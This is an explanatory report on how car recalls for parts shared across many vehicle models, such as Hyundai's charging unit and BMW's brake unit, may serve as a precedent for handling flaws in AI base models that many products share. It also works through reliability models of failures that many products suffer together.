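# Car recalls for shared parts as a precedent for flaws in AI base models

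## Shared parts in cars and shared base models in AI

In a car recall, a carmaker notifies owners of a safety defect and remedies it free of charge. Recalls can become very large when many car models contain the same part, because a fault in that part may affect all of them. Similarly, companies build chatbots, tutoring programs, coding tools and search features on large AI models that other companies trained, and a weakness in one of those AI models may appear in many of the products built on it. The United States has had a federal law on vehicle safety recalls since 1966 but has no comparable law for AI models. The car industry's record is therefore a natural place to look for ways to handle a flaw that many products share, provided that the two cases are alike.

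### How carmakers share parts

A shared platform is a set of structural, chassis and drive parts that a carmaker uses to build several models, often under several brands. The chassis is the load-bearing base of the car, including the wheels and suspension, and the drive parts, such as the motor and transmission, make the car move. Bodies, seats and dashboards differ from model to model, so a buyer may not notice that two cars are largely the same mechanically.

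Karl Brauer, an editor at the car-valuation company Kelley Blue Book, described the history of sharing parts between car models in *Automotive Recalls Will Only Increase, But It's Not Why You'd Think* (International Business Times, about 2014). Henry Ford's Model T already had interchangeable parts, but they served only one model. From 1964 to 1981, General Motors built Pontiacs, Chevrolets, Oldsmobiles and Buicks on one base, with different engines and suspensions. Between the late 1980s and the early 2000s, carmakers began to share entire systems across size classes, so that the Honda Odyssey minivan was, in Brauer's words, "just a stretched Accord". Volkswagen went further with its MQB system, in which engineers fix certain points on the chassis and may vary everything else. The company expected to build 40 models that way.

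A current example is the Electric-Global Modular Platform (E-GMP) of Hyundai Motor Group, the South Korean owner of the Hyundai, Kia and Genesis brands. The group unveiled it in December 2020 and began using it in mass-produced cars in 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai's E-GMP Captivates the World... Transforming the Electric Vehicle Landscape*. Tesla, Volkswagen and General Motors already had or were developing their own electric platforms. Kia's announcement, *EV Platform E-GMP* (2020), describes what the cars have in common. The battery pack lies under the floor and is made up of standard modules, whose number varies by vehicle. The motor, the transmission and the inverter, which controls the motor, form a single compact unit. Another shared part, the Integrated Charging Control Unit (ICCU), charges the battery and can also use it to power other electrical equipment.

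By March 2026 the Wikipedia article *Hyundai Electric Global Modular Platform* listed nine models on the platform: Hyundai's Ioniq 5, Ioniq 6, Ioniq 9 and Elexio, Kia's EV3, EV4, EV6 and EV9, and the Genesis GV60. The EV3 and EV4 have a 400-volt electrical system and the other seven have an 800-volt one, although the 2020 announcement had described 800-volt charging as standard. Knowing that two cars share a platform is therefore not enough to tell whether they share a given part.

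Carmakers buy some of these parts from suppliers, which make them and often do much of the detailed engineering. The carmaker typically designs the platform, sets the requirements for each part, assembles the vehicle and sells it under its own name. Because one supplier can serve competing carmakers, a part may be used more widely than any platform. Fortune's *The Takata airbag recall is now a full-blown crisis* (2016) reported that the Japanese supplier Takata held almost a third of the world airbag market.

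Sharing parts saves money mainly because much of a part's cost is fixed, however many the factory makes. Engineers must design and test the part, and the factory must buy moulds, dies and fixtures specific to it. If these fixed costs total F, materials and labour cost c per unit, and the factory makes N units, the average cost of a unit is c + F/N. For example, if F is an invented $60 million and the part goes into one model that sells 50,000 cars, the fixed cost is $1,200 per car. If five such models share the part, it falls to $240. High volume tends to lower c too, because a carmaker that orders more of one part can bargain for a better price. The carmaker also saves on storage because it stocks fewer different parts. Hyundai Motor Group also said that standard modules would let it expand its electric lineup relatively quickly.

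Making a shared part in high volume lowers its cost but also makes any recall larger. After General Motors and Toyota recalled 9 million vehicles within a few weeks, Brauer attributed the figures to "shared platforms". A large recall is not by itself a sign of poor engineering. A carmaker that replaces five designs with one has fewer designs that can go wrong and can spend more on testing the one it keeps, but more cars are at risk if that design fails.

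### Recalls, safety defects and common-mode failures

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees US vehicle recalls, sets vehicle safety standards and conducts investigations (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A recall doesn't always require a visit to a garage. In February 2023, Tesla agreed to recall cars with its "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance software, and the only remedy was an over-the-air update. Fortune (2023) explained that "recall" refers to a procedure under federal law and NHTSA's supervision, whatever form the repair takes. This legal meaning is the useful one for AI because a model can't be physically returned for repair.

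A safety defect is a fault in a vehicle or one of its parts that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash, injury or death. Takata's airbags had a safety defect because they could explode with too much force in an accident and spray metal fragments at the people in the car.

A common-mode failure occurs when several products fail from one shared cause. In the Takata case, for example, the same supplier's airbags failed in more than one make of car. By June 2016, reports had linked the airbags to 11 deaths, ten of them in Hondas. If two cars break down in the same week for unrelated reasons, the timing is only a coincidence, and recalling one would not fix the other.

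### What a base model is and how products use it

A base model, often called a "foundation model", is a large AI model that serves as the starting point for other products. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford University report, introduced the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data and can then adapt to a wide range of tasks. Training usually begins with a task that needs no human labelling, such as predicting a missing word in a sentence. The training program compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. It repeats this over a vast amount of text. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had 175 billion parameters, and people could use it for new tasks by describing them in words.

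The organisation that trains a base model and offers it to others is the provider. A product maker is a company that builds an AI product on a base model it did not train. Product makers share base models for reasons similar to those that lead carmakers to share platforms. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) argues that the large amount of capital needed to train a large model, together with high returns to scale, limits the number of companies that can do it. In the formula above, F is very large. Other companies can avoid that expense because, as *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) notes, base models made powerful AI available without training from scratch. Each additional airbag needs new materials, whereas another copy of a model's parameters costs almost nothing, although running it takes computing power. The incentive to share is therefore,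 if anything, stronger than in cars.

Product makers can use a base model in several ways, which differ in how much of the model ends up in the product. The simplest is to call a hosted model, which the provider runs on its own computers. The product sends a request through an application programming interface (API), a standard channel between programs, and receives the model's output. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider* (2026) describes such models as "ready-to-use" components and says that application developers may have no insight into how they work internally.

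Many product makers have their product add text to each request it sends to the model, either a standing instruction or passages that a search program has picked from the company's files. This changes the model's input but not its parameters. NAIAC's *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023), from a US advisory committee on AI, gives the example of a model that answers questions about one company's products and services.

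Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose, does change the parameters. Hopkins and colleagues describe an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a language model, and the app's developer fine-tunes it on datasets from two hospitals, so the product has at least four contributors. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify a model can weaken the provider's safety features or add capabilities that raise the risk, sometimes unintentionally. A fine-tuned product may therefore have its own flaws as well as those of the base model.

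In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The new model need not contain any of the other's parameters, so the two are linked more loosely than cars that share a part.

Finally, a provider may release open weights, publishing the model's parameters for anyone to download, copy and run. A product maker can then add documents, fine-tune the model or distil it on its own computers, where the provider cannot see the changes. *Ecosystem Graphs* (2023), a survey of which datasets, models and products depend on one another, found that openly released models and datasets were often not monitored at all. At the time, the model-sharing site Hugging Face alone held more than 150,000 models.

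Companies often do not disclose which models their products run on, so it is hard to establish how heavily the market depends on a few models. The available counts are old. According to the Stanford report, almost all leading language-processing systems in 2021 were adaptations of a handful of models. *Ecosystem Graphs* recorded more than a dozen products dependent on OpenAI's GPT-4 that companies announced in a single week of March 2023. *Fragile Foundations* (Washington, 2025) described Microsoft Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as ubiquitous. The 2021 and 2023 counts show how quickly many products can come to depend on one model, but they are no guide to current market shares.

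### The two supply chains side by side

The example for cars is Takata's airbags, and the example for AI is GPT-4, which the education organisation Khan Academy has used. The roles in the two industries correspond as follows.

| Role | Cars | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared component | Part (airbag) | Base model (GPT-4) |
| Maker of the component | Supplier (Takata) | Provider (OpenAI) |
| Maker of the finished product | Carmaker (Honda) | Product maker (Khan Academy) |
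| Person at the end of the chain | Owner | User |

An AI provider is more like a supplier such as Takata than a carmaker with a shared platform, such as Hyundai Motor Group with E-GMP. Hyundai shares the platform among its own brands and can check its own records to see which parts it fitted to which car. An AI provider sells to many separate companies, as Takata did. But providers also sell finished products of their own, so one company can occupy two rows of the table. OpenAI, for example, offers both GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

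The comparison in the first row is the least exact. A mechanic can unbolt an airbag, read its part number and fit another without changing the rest of the car. It is hard to tell from a fine-tuned model alone which earlier models and datasets went into it, and harder still to remove one. This matters for recalls because, as Hopkins and colleagues note, modular parts make it easier to trace failures and assign liability. The contrast is weaker for a product that calls a hosted model, since the base model remains a separate component that the product maker can, in principle, replace.

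### Where the comparison comes from

The worry about shared flaws in AI goes back to the 2021 Stanford report. When many applications rest on one base model, any improvement to the model benefits them all, but the model also becomes a single point of failure. Its developers cannot fully foresee how it will fail, because its abilities emerge from training and are not designed one by one. Bommasani and colleagues concluded that its defects "are inherited by all the adapted models downstream". Later evidence does not fully support the word "all". In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether sharing a base model makes failures coincide and got mixed results.

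The Stanford warning concerned inherited flaws and did not depend on a comparison with cars. Few authors have since compared AI specifically with car recalls, and those who look for precedents mostly turn to other industries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examines what lessons the US Food and Drug Administration offers for overseeing base models. Williams and colleagues take their case studies from medicines, aviation, chemicals and food. When car recalls are mentioned, they are often only a figure of speech. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, demanded in October 2026 that companies take AI agents off the market "just like a car with defective brakes" (*We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*), but his argument was about unsafe agents, not a component that many products share. Bernstein's *From bans to recalls* (2026)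 proposes recalls of AI companion bots as a public-health measure.

*Ecosystem Graphs* makes the fullest comparison, in a short passage that describes car recalls as working in two directions. If a batch of brakes is substandard, established procedures identify the cars that contain them. If drivers report similar faults in several cars, perhaps from different manufacturers, investigators can trace the faults back to a part the cars share. Both processes rely on a regulator, a complaints hotline, published standards and a known process of investigation. By the paper's count, recalls since the 1966 law had covered more than 390 million cars.

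The authors doubted that anything similar would happen in AI. They considered what would follow if someone showed that an attacker had planted harmful material in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. They saw no reliable way for the news to reach Stable Diffusion's developers, then the companies that had built applications on it, and then those companies' users. Khan Academy and OpenAI could presumably sort out a problem between themselves, but a member of the public had no dependable way to send a complaint up the chain and have it taken seriously.

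Part of their explanation was that AI had no counterpart to NHTSA, and proposals to fill that gap in the United States are still being made. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to vet AI models, like Finra, which polices US stockbrokers, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Two months later the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called for a new federal commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, citing the agencies for nuclear power, the environment and consumer finance as examples.

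## How one chassis or drive part carries a defect into many models

A part shared by several car models can be defective in four ways. Its design may be faulty, the factory may have made some copies badly, the part may not suit one of the models, or its software may contain an error. The kind of fault affects how many cars have it and which repair will work.

### Four ways a shared part can fail

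A design fault is an error in the plans for a part, such as a wire too thin for the current it must carry. Every copy of the part has the fault, whichever car model it goes into, but not every copy breaks. A car that makes short trips in mild weather may never strain the part enough to break it.

A production fault arises when a factory departs from the plans, so only copies from certain batches have it. BMW's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-697* (2024), filed on the form that carmakers submit to NHTSA for a US recall, describes a small example. In July 2024, two brake units failed tests at the end of the assembly line in Shenyang, China. BMW sent them to the supplier, and analysis revealed a bad weld on the motor shaft. After a review of production records and photographs, BMW recalled only 309 US vehicles, but they spanned 15 model lines of its BMW, MINI and Rolls-Royce brands. The company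 estimated that all 309 had the fault.

Poor fit is a mismatch between a sound part and one of the models that use it. According to London Business School's *Does component sharing help or hurt reliability*, the demands on a braking system depend on the car's weight, top speed and stopping distance. A brake rotor, the metal disc that the brake pads grip to slow a wheel, may therefore work well in a light car but wear out early in a heavier one, and an identical replacement would wear out just as fast.

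A software fault is an error in a program that the carmaker installs in many vehicles. Unlike welds, which vary slightly, copies of a program are identical, so every vehicle with the faulty version has the error.

A base model resembles software in this respect. Two companies that download the same open weights get exactly the same parameters, so neither can get a badly made copy. Poor fit can also occur in AI, since a product maker may put a sound base model to a use that the provider never tested. But as with car parts, a flaw present in every copy does not necessarily cause trouble in every product.

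### The charging unit in Hyundai, Kia and Genesis cars

The ICCU, the shared charging unit in Hyundai, Kia and Genesis electric cars, led to two rounds of US recalls in 2024. An electric car has a large high-voltage battery for the motor and a small 12-volt battery for its low-voltage equipment. The ICCU converts high voltage to low voltage to keep the small battery charged, as an alternator does in a petrol car. It does this using transistors called MOSFETs, which switch current on and off.

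According to Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-868* (2024), voltage spikes at the start and end of charging stress the integrated charging control unit (ICCU), as does heat during charging or driving. If a transistor fails, it can blow a fuse, and the ICCU then stops charging the 12-volt battery, which slowly drains as it powers the car's equipment. When the car detects the fault, it sounds a chime, lights warning lamps and enters a "fail-safe" mode, which allows full power at first and then gradually less. Airbags, brakes and power steering still work. Once the 12-volt battery is empty, the car loses all drive power, even if the large battery is still well charged.

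The amount of warning a driver gets is less certain. Hyundai said fail-safe mode lasts roughly 20 to 40 minutes, long enough to leave a motorway. But InsideEVs reported that NHTSA had received 30 complaints about the 2022 Hyundai Ioniq 5 when it opened an investigation, and that many of these owners had heard a loud pop, seen a warning and immediately lost some or all power.

Hyundai's *Requested Chronology of Events Leading Up to Decision* begins in October 2022, when engineers examining integrated charging control units returned under warranty noticed heat damage on the transistors. In January 2023 they began trying to reproduce the failure. NHTSA contacted Hyundai about owners' complaints that April, and in June it opened an investigation into about 39,500 cars of one model and model year. An amended chronology, submitted in December 2024, includes a joint test with NHTSA from September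 2023, in which the car kept full power for 10 minutes and stalled completely after about 21 to 26 minutes. This single test doesn't establish what happened to the owners who reported losing power immediately.

The first recalls came in March 2024, about 17 months after the first signs of heat damage. By then the number of cars involved had grown from 39,500 to about 147,000, across six models. Hyundai's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-204* (2024) covered 98,878 Hyundai and Genesis vehicles, and Kia's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-200* (2024) covered 48,232 Kia EV6s. In November 2024 both companies replaced these recalls with larger ones.

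| Model | First recall, March 2024 | Second recall, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Ioniq 5 | 69,316 | 101,194 |
| Hyundai Ioniq 6 | 18,017 | 28,960 |
| Genesis GV60 | 6,709 | 8,161 |
| Genesis GV70 (electric) | 3,083 | 5,273 |
| Genesis G80 (electric) | 753 | 2,001 |
| Kia EV6 | 48,232 | 62,872 |

Hyundai's official totals, 98,878 and 145,642, are slightly higher than the sums of its model figures.

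The recalls included the electric GV70 and G80, which are not among the nine models on the shared E-GMP platform. The Kia EV9 is on the platform but was in neither recall, although owners have reported trouble with its charging unit as well. Part numbers also differed between the recalled models. In its first filing, Hyundai listed a different ICCU part number for each of its five models, and Kia listed another for the EV6. A search for the Ioniq 5's part number alone would have missed the other five models, even though all the units came from one supplier, Hyundai Mobis, and could fail in the same way.

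The evidence suggests a design fault, though neither carmaker called it one. The same failure occurred in six models and over more than two years of production, whereas a bad batch would have affected a narrower range of cars. The main remedy was also to change how every unit operates.

That remedy was new software. The first version prevented excess current, lowered the voltage peak at the end of charging and changed the point at which the electric water pump starts cooling the system. Dealers replaced the ICCU and its fuse only where necessary. This was not enough, so the second version added a "soft start" to the converter's output, which prevents voltage spikes at both the start and end of charging. Hyundai had mentioned only the spikes at the end of charging in its first filing.

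The second recall therefore included cars that dealers had already repaired. Hyundai's *Safety Recall 272* (2024) told dealers that every such car would have to come back. The recall also included newer cars, because Hyundai had been installing the first remedy's software at the factory since about the start of March 2024. Kia's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-867* (2024) explicitly added cars built with that software. New cars were thus leaving the factory with an inadequate repair already installed. AI providers face the same hazard when they build a correction into a base model, because all later copies will include it even if it is inadequate.

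The update took about 24 minutes. If a dealer found a particular fault code stored in the car, the dealer also had to replace the ICCU and fuse, which required a more highly trained technician. When Hyundai filed the second recall, it knew of no confirmed crashes, injuries or fires from the defect in the United States or Canada.

Both companies estimated in each filing that 1% of the recalled vehicles had the defect, which would be about 2,100 of the 208,514 cars in the two November recalls. Surveys suggest that more owners had trouble. According to Consumer Reports' *Hyundai's and Kia's Charging Unit Issues Cause Problems for EV Owners*, between 2% and 10% of Hyundai and Kia EV owners had problems related to the ICCU, depending on the model and year, while the average rate of charging problems in other electric cars from 2023 to 2025 was 1% or less. Owner surveys may include faults that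 the recall did not cover, so the survey figures and the companies' estimates are not strictly comparable. But Kia described damage that builds up "over time", so an estimate from 2024 would be too low for the same cars a year or two later.

Owners brought in most of the cars. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V868* (2026), 132,509 Hyundai and Genesis vehicles had been remedied by the end of March 2026, a completion rate of 91%. Another 2,241 had left the recall population because they were scrapped, stolen or exported. The number remedied per quarter fell from about 58,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to 2,300 in the first quarter of 2026. For Kia's second recall, a copy of NHTSA's data titled *Loss of drive power from damaged charging unit* gives a completion rate of 89.97%.

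Even after a car received the recall's new software, its ICCU could still fail. Consumer Reports heard from owners who had needed several replacement units in the same car. In April 2026 Hyundai extended its US warranty on the ICCU from the usual 10 years or 100,000 miles to 15 years or 180,000 miles (Electrek, 2026). Hyundai's *DTC Verification* (2026), a May 2026 notice to dealers, lists Ioniq 5 and Ioniq 6 cars built up to the autumn of 2024 and includes later owners as well as the first. Unlike a recall, which repairs a car before the part fails, a warranty pays once it has failed. Hyundai said it extended the warranty because of its monitoring of the units' performance, and the length of the cover suggests that it expected some of them to keep failing.

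### The brake unit in BMW, MINI and Rolls-Royce cars

In 2024, a fault in one chassis part, a brake unit, affected most of BMW Group's range. The German supplier Continental made the unit, known as an integrated brake system. Such a system combines parts that are separate in older cars: the master cylinder, which turns pressure on the pedal into fluid pressure; the booster, which adds to the driver's effort; and the electronics for anti-lock braking and stability control. Combining them saves weight and space, but it also allows one fault to disable several functions at once.

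BMW's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-104* (2024) warned that the brake booster could lose power and that anti-lock braking and stability control might then fail. The driver could still brake mechanically, and the parking brake would come on automatically to help, but the car might need more distance to stop.

BMW took more than two years to find out how far the fault extended, according to Roberts (2024) in the trade publication Just Auto. Customers and dealers began complaining in June 2022. In October 2023 BMW started an in-depth review, which found interference with the electrical signals in the brake system, and in February 2024 it recalled about 80,000 US cars. It realised only in August that as many as 1.5 million cars worldwide might contain the faulty part.

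The US recall grew with it, to 278,275 vehicles in late August 2024 by BMW's count, which the company revised to 266,716 in October. The vehicles came from 18 model lines with petrol, hybrid and electric drive, and included about 88,000 BMW X5s and 688 Rolls-Royce Spectres. A two-door MINI and a Rolls-Royce have little in common besides this part, so here too the shared part spread the defect more widely than a shared platform would have.

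It is hard to say whether this was a design fault or a production fault. BMW left the "cause" field of its filing blank. According to Just Auto, Continental blamed an electronic component that "might have an impaired functionality". BMW estimated that 1% of the vehicles had the defect. That rate would fit either a weak design that rarely fails or a production fault that BMW could not trace to particular batches, although it had traced the bad weld that way.

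The companies' cost estimates differed widely. BMW Group announced in September 2024 that the problem affected over 1.5 million vehicles and would add a "high three-digit million amount" to its warranty costs for the quarter. It also cut its forecast profit margin for the year from 8–10% to 6–7%, partly because it had stopped delivering unsold cars and partly because demand in China was weak. Fortune (2024) reported that Continental expected only a small proportion of the units to need replacing and set aside a sum in the mid-double-digit millions of euros.

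The assumptions behind these figures may have been very different. If BMW's sum was about €800 million, it came to about €530 per vehicle, while Continental's €50 million came to about €33. BMW can hardly have expected to replace only 1% of the units, because replacing 15,000 would then have cost more than €50,000 per car. In the United States, it planned to replace the unit in every recalled car, although it had no parts available at first. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V104* (2025) lists 169,732 US vehicles, or 64%, as remedied by the third quarter of 2025.

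In July 2026, AUMOVIO, formerly Continental's automotive division, agreed to pay a total of €350 million to settle all legal proceedings with BMW over the brakes (AUMOVIO, 2026). That was several times what Continental had first set aside. BMW still uses shared brake units from this supplier, and under the same agreement it will keep buying AUMOVIO's current integrated brake system until the mid-2030s.

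### Corrosion in Honda's rear subframes

Whether a shared fault causes harm can also depend on where people drive. In June 2026 Honda recalled 880,514 Pilot, Passport, Ridgeline and Acura MDX vehicles because of their rear subframe, the metal frame that carries the rear suspension. According to Honda's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V365* (2026), paint on subframes from one supplier, F&P Georgia, could peel near a weld. Road salt might then corrode the metal until the suspension mounting broke. Honda limited the recall to vehicles sold in 22 states and Washington, D.C., where road crews spread a lot of salt, and left out identical vehicles sold elsewhere.

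The fault was in how the supplier coated the part, and it affected more than a few batches, since the recalled vehicles date from 2013 to 2023. Honda first noticed a difference in paint quality in December 2021 and received the first report of the problem, from Canada, in September 2025. At the time of the recall, Honda had no US warranty claims and no reports of injuries, and it estimated that 1% of the recalled vehicles had the defect.

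### Stellantis's rear-view camera software

Two months later Stellantis, the owner of Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram, recalled almost as many vehicles for a software error in the radio, which also displays the picture from the rear-view camera. Chrysler's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V531* (2026) covers 844,027 US vehicles in 16 model lines, from 211,114 Ram 1500 pickups down to three electric Ram ProMaster vans. In all of them the screen might stay blank without warning when the driver reversed, which breaks a federal safety standard. Vimal (2026) reported a worldwide total of more than 955,000 vehicles.

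Chrysler opened its investigation on 7 May 2026 and decided on 6 August that the vehicles did not comply. The remedy was a software update that required no replacement parts. Some cars could receive it over the air, and others from a USB stick at a dealer. Chrysler estimated that 100% of the vehicles had the defect, a much higher share than for the charging units, brakes and subframes.

| US recall | Faulty item | Vehicles | Estimated share with the defect |
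|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Genesis, November 2024 | Charging unit | 145,642 | 1% |
| Kia, November 2024 | Charging unit | 62,872 | 1% |
| BMW, MINI and Rolls-Royce, 2024 | Brake unit | 266,716 | 1% |
| BMW, MINI and Rolls-Royce, September 2024 | Weld in brake unit | 309 | 100% |
| Honda and Acura, June 2026 | Rear subframe | 880,514 | 1% |
| Chrysler, Dodge, Jeep and Ram, August 2026 | Radio software | 844,027 | 100% |

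Hardware faults don't always affect 1% of vehicles while software faults affect all of them. The bad weld was a hardware fault, but BMW had narrowed that recall to cars it expected to be faulty. The 1% figures are also somewhat doubtful, because four carmakers gave the same round number for three quite different parts, and Honda did so without a single US warranty claim. The carmakers probably meant "few" and had not measured the share.

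The percentages also seem to measure different things. Chrysler counted every vehicle that contained the faulty program, even though the screen might work most of the time. Hyundai seems to have counted only the vehicles in which the charging unit had failed or would fail. If it had counted every car whose software allowed the damaging voltage spikes, its figure would also have been 100%. Similarly, a flaw in a base model may be present in every product built on it but cause failures in only a few, so an estimate of how many are "affected" means little unless it is clear whether it includes every product with the flaw or only those that fail.

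### Shared brake rotors at Ford

Recall figures show how far a defect in a shared part spreads, but they cannot show whether sharing makes the part more or less likely to fail. Ramdas and Randall (2008) tested the effect of sharing on brake rotors at Ford in *Does Component Sharing Help or Hurt Reliability?*

Sharing a rotor across several car models could plausibly make it less reliable or more reliable. A rotor designed for one model can match that car's weight and speed, so it should last longer than one that has to suit several. But a company makes more copies of a shared rotor, so its workers should get better at making it, and complaints from drivers should reveal more flaws for engineers to correct.

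The researchers defined reliability as the average time until a part fails. They identified 56 different rotors and 693 reported failures, using complaints compiled by the US Department of Transportation and data from motor research companies. They took each car's weight, horsepower and other features from industry yearbooks. In half of the observations, two models shared the rotor.

The evidence supported both arguments. Rotors became more reliable as Ford gained experience with them, and rotors designed for a single model were significantly more reliable than shared ones. According to London Business School's summary, the benefit of experience was greatest when all the volume came from one model. In a hypothetical case, Ford would learn more from 200,000 rotors for one model than from 100,000 for each of two. This is likely because different models often come from different assembly lines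 or plants, and what workers learn at one may not reach the other. A carmaker that shares a part may therefore gain less from the higher volume than the total suggests.

However, the study is a thin basis for a general rule. Ford did not assign rotors to models at random, so the cars that got their own rotor may have differed in ways the yearbooks do not record, such as how their owners drove. Complaints cover only some failures. A brake rotor is a simple mechanical part that wears down with use, and results from one such part at one company may not apply to a charging unit, let alone to software. Most importantly for recalls, Ramdas and Randall measured how long rotors lasted, not how many models failed together.

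## Estimating how many products can fail together

A company can estimate how much a shared part raises the risk that many of its products will fail at once, even before any defect appears. Sharing a part can leave the average number of defective products unchanged while replacing frequent small problems with rare large ones.

### Ten products with and without a shared part

Suppose a company sells ten products, such as car models or AI applications, and each has a 1% chance of having a serious defect. If the causes are independent, a defect in one product does not change the odds for the others, so the company can multiply the probabilities. The chance that all ten are sound is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, which leaves a 9.6% chance that at least one is defective. The chance that all ten are defective is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion.

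Now suppose that all ten products contain the same part and that nothing else can go wrong. Either all ten are defective or none are, so the chance that at least one is defective and the chance that all ten are defective are both 1%.

In both cases, the expected number of defective products is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per company, or about 100 across 1,000 such companies. With independent causes, about 96 of those companies would have a defective product, and only about four would have more than one. With a shared part, only about ten companies would have defective products, but each would have to recall its whole range.

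Ten defects at once often do more than ten times the harm of one, because replacement parts may run out, as they did at first in BMW's brake recall, and customers may have no unaffected product to switch to. Defects that occur together can therefore do more harm on average than defects that occur separately, even if the expected number of defects is the same.

### The beta-factor model

Most products share some causes of failure and not others. Reliability engineers often describe this with the beta-factor model, which they developed for safety equipment with backups, such as the pumps in a nuclear power plant. In this model, a fraction β of each item's failures come from a common cause that makes every item fail, and the rest are independent.

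If each product has a probability p of being defective, the common cause occurs with probability βp, and each product also becomes defective on its own with probability (1 − β)p. For n products,

- the chance that at least one is defective is 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)ⁿ;
- the chance that all are defective is βp + (1 − βp)((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

The table gives the results for ten products with p = 1%. The expected number of defective products stays at about 0.1 throughout.

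| Share of defects with a common cause (β) | At least one defective | All ten defective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | practically 0 |
| 10% | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 1% |

Even if only one defect in ten has a common cause, the chance that all ten products are defective rises from practically zero to one in 1,000, but the chance that at least one is defective hardly changes. A company that looks only at how often its products go wrong could therefore overlook the common cause until it made all ten defective.

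Choosing β is hard because joint failures are rare. A company has few to base an estimate on, and a new product has none. The model is also crude because it assumes a common cause disables either every item or none. Nuclear engineers now mostly use extended versions in which a common cause may disable only some items.

Products that share a defect need not break down at the same time. For the charging-unit software in the Hyundai and Kia recalls, β was close to 1 across the six models, but the chance that all the cars would stall in the same week was negligible. A flaw in a base model can be more dangerous than a car defect if an attacker can trigger it in many products on the same day.

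### What a second source buys

A company can limit how many products one defect affects by buying from two suppliers or building on two base models. Suppose that five of the ten products use part A and five use part B, and that each part has an independent 1% chance of a defect. The chance that all ten products are defective falls from 1% to 0.01%. But the chance of having to recall something nearly doubles, to 1.99%, because either part could be defective. The expected number of defective products is still 0.1.

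This hundredfold reduction in risk requires defects in A and B to be independent. If 10% of the defects in each have a common cause, the chance that all ten products are defective is 0.11%, so the second source reduces the risk about ninefold. If half have a common cause, the second source only halves the risk.

Two suppliers that build a part from the same drawings will both reproduce any error in the drawings. A second supplier therefore protects the carmaker against a bad weld or a bad batch at one factory, but not against a design fault. To protect against a design fault, the carmaker must pay for a second design. In the earlier example of five models that share a part, this would double the fixed cost per car from $240 to $480.

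In AI, common training data may play the same role as common drawings. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses what happens when several models learn from one dataset that contains no examples of a small group of people. If the group is a fraction q of the population and the dataset has n randomly chosen people, the chance that the dataset misses the group is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a group of one in 1,000 and a dataset of 1,000 people, that is 37%. Every model trained on a dataset that misses the group may fail on the same people, however accurate it is otherwise.

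Training another model on the same data does not make up for a missing group, but collecting more data makes missing the group less likely. With 5,000 people, the chance falls to 0.7%. Other errors arise from random choices during training, such as the model's starting parameters. Cohen and colleagues show that training several models on the same data can help with these errors, because the chance that every model makes the error falls quickly as the number of models grows. A second base model is therefore most useful if its developer also used different data, but a product maker may have no way to check this.

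### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers have long tried to make systems more reliable by using separate designs. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting one another. A computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. If three versions each give a wrong answer 1% of the time and fail independently, at least two are wrong at the same time in only 0.03% of cases.

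*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. The researchers asked 27 students at two US universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

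Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

The shared faults that the researchers first analysed all occurred at both universities, so contact between the students does not explain them. The common cause was the problem itself, since some parts of it were harder for everyone. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

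In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined 23 models with five coding agents, which are systems that let a model write and test software, and asked for the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. They then ran those 48 programs on one million cases. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

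The most common mistake was geometrical. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. This mistake appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in different languages.

Ron and colleagues also tested whether voting would reduce failures. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two of the three were wrong. The average fell from 387 failures per million cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

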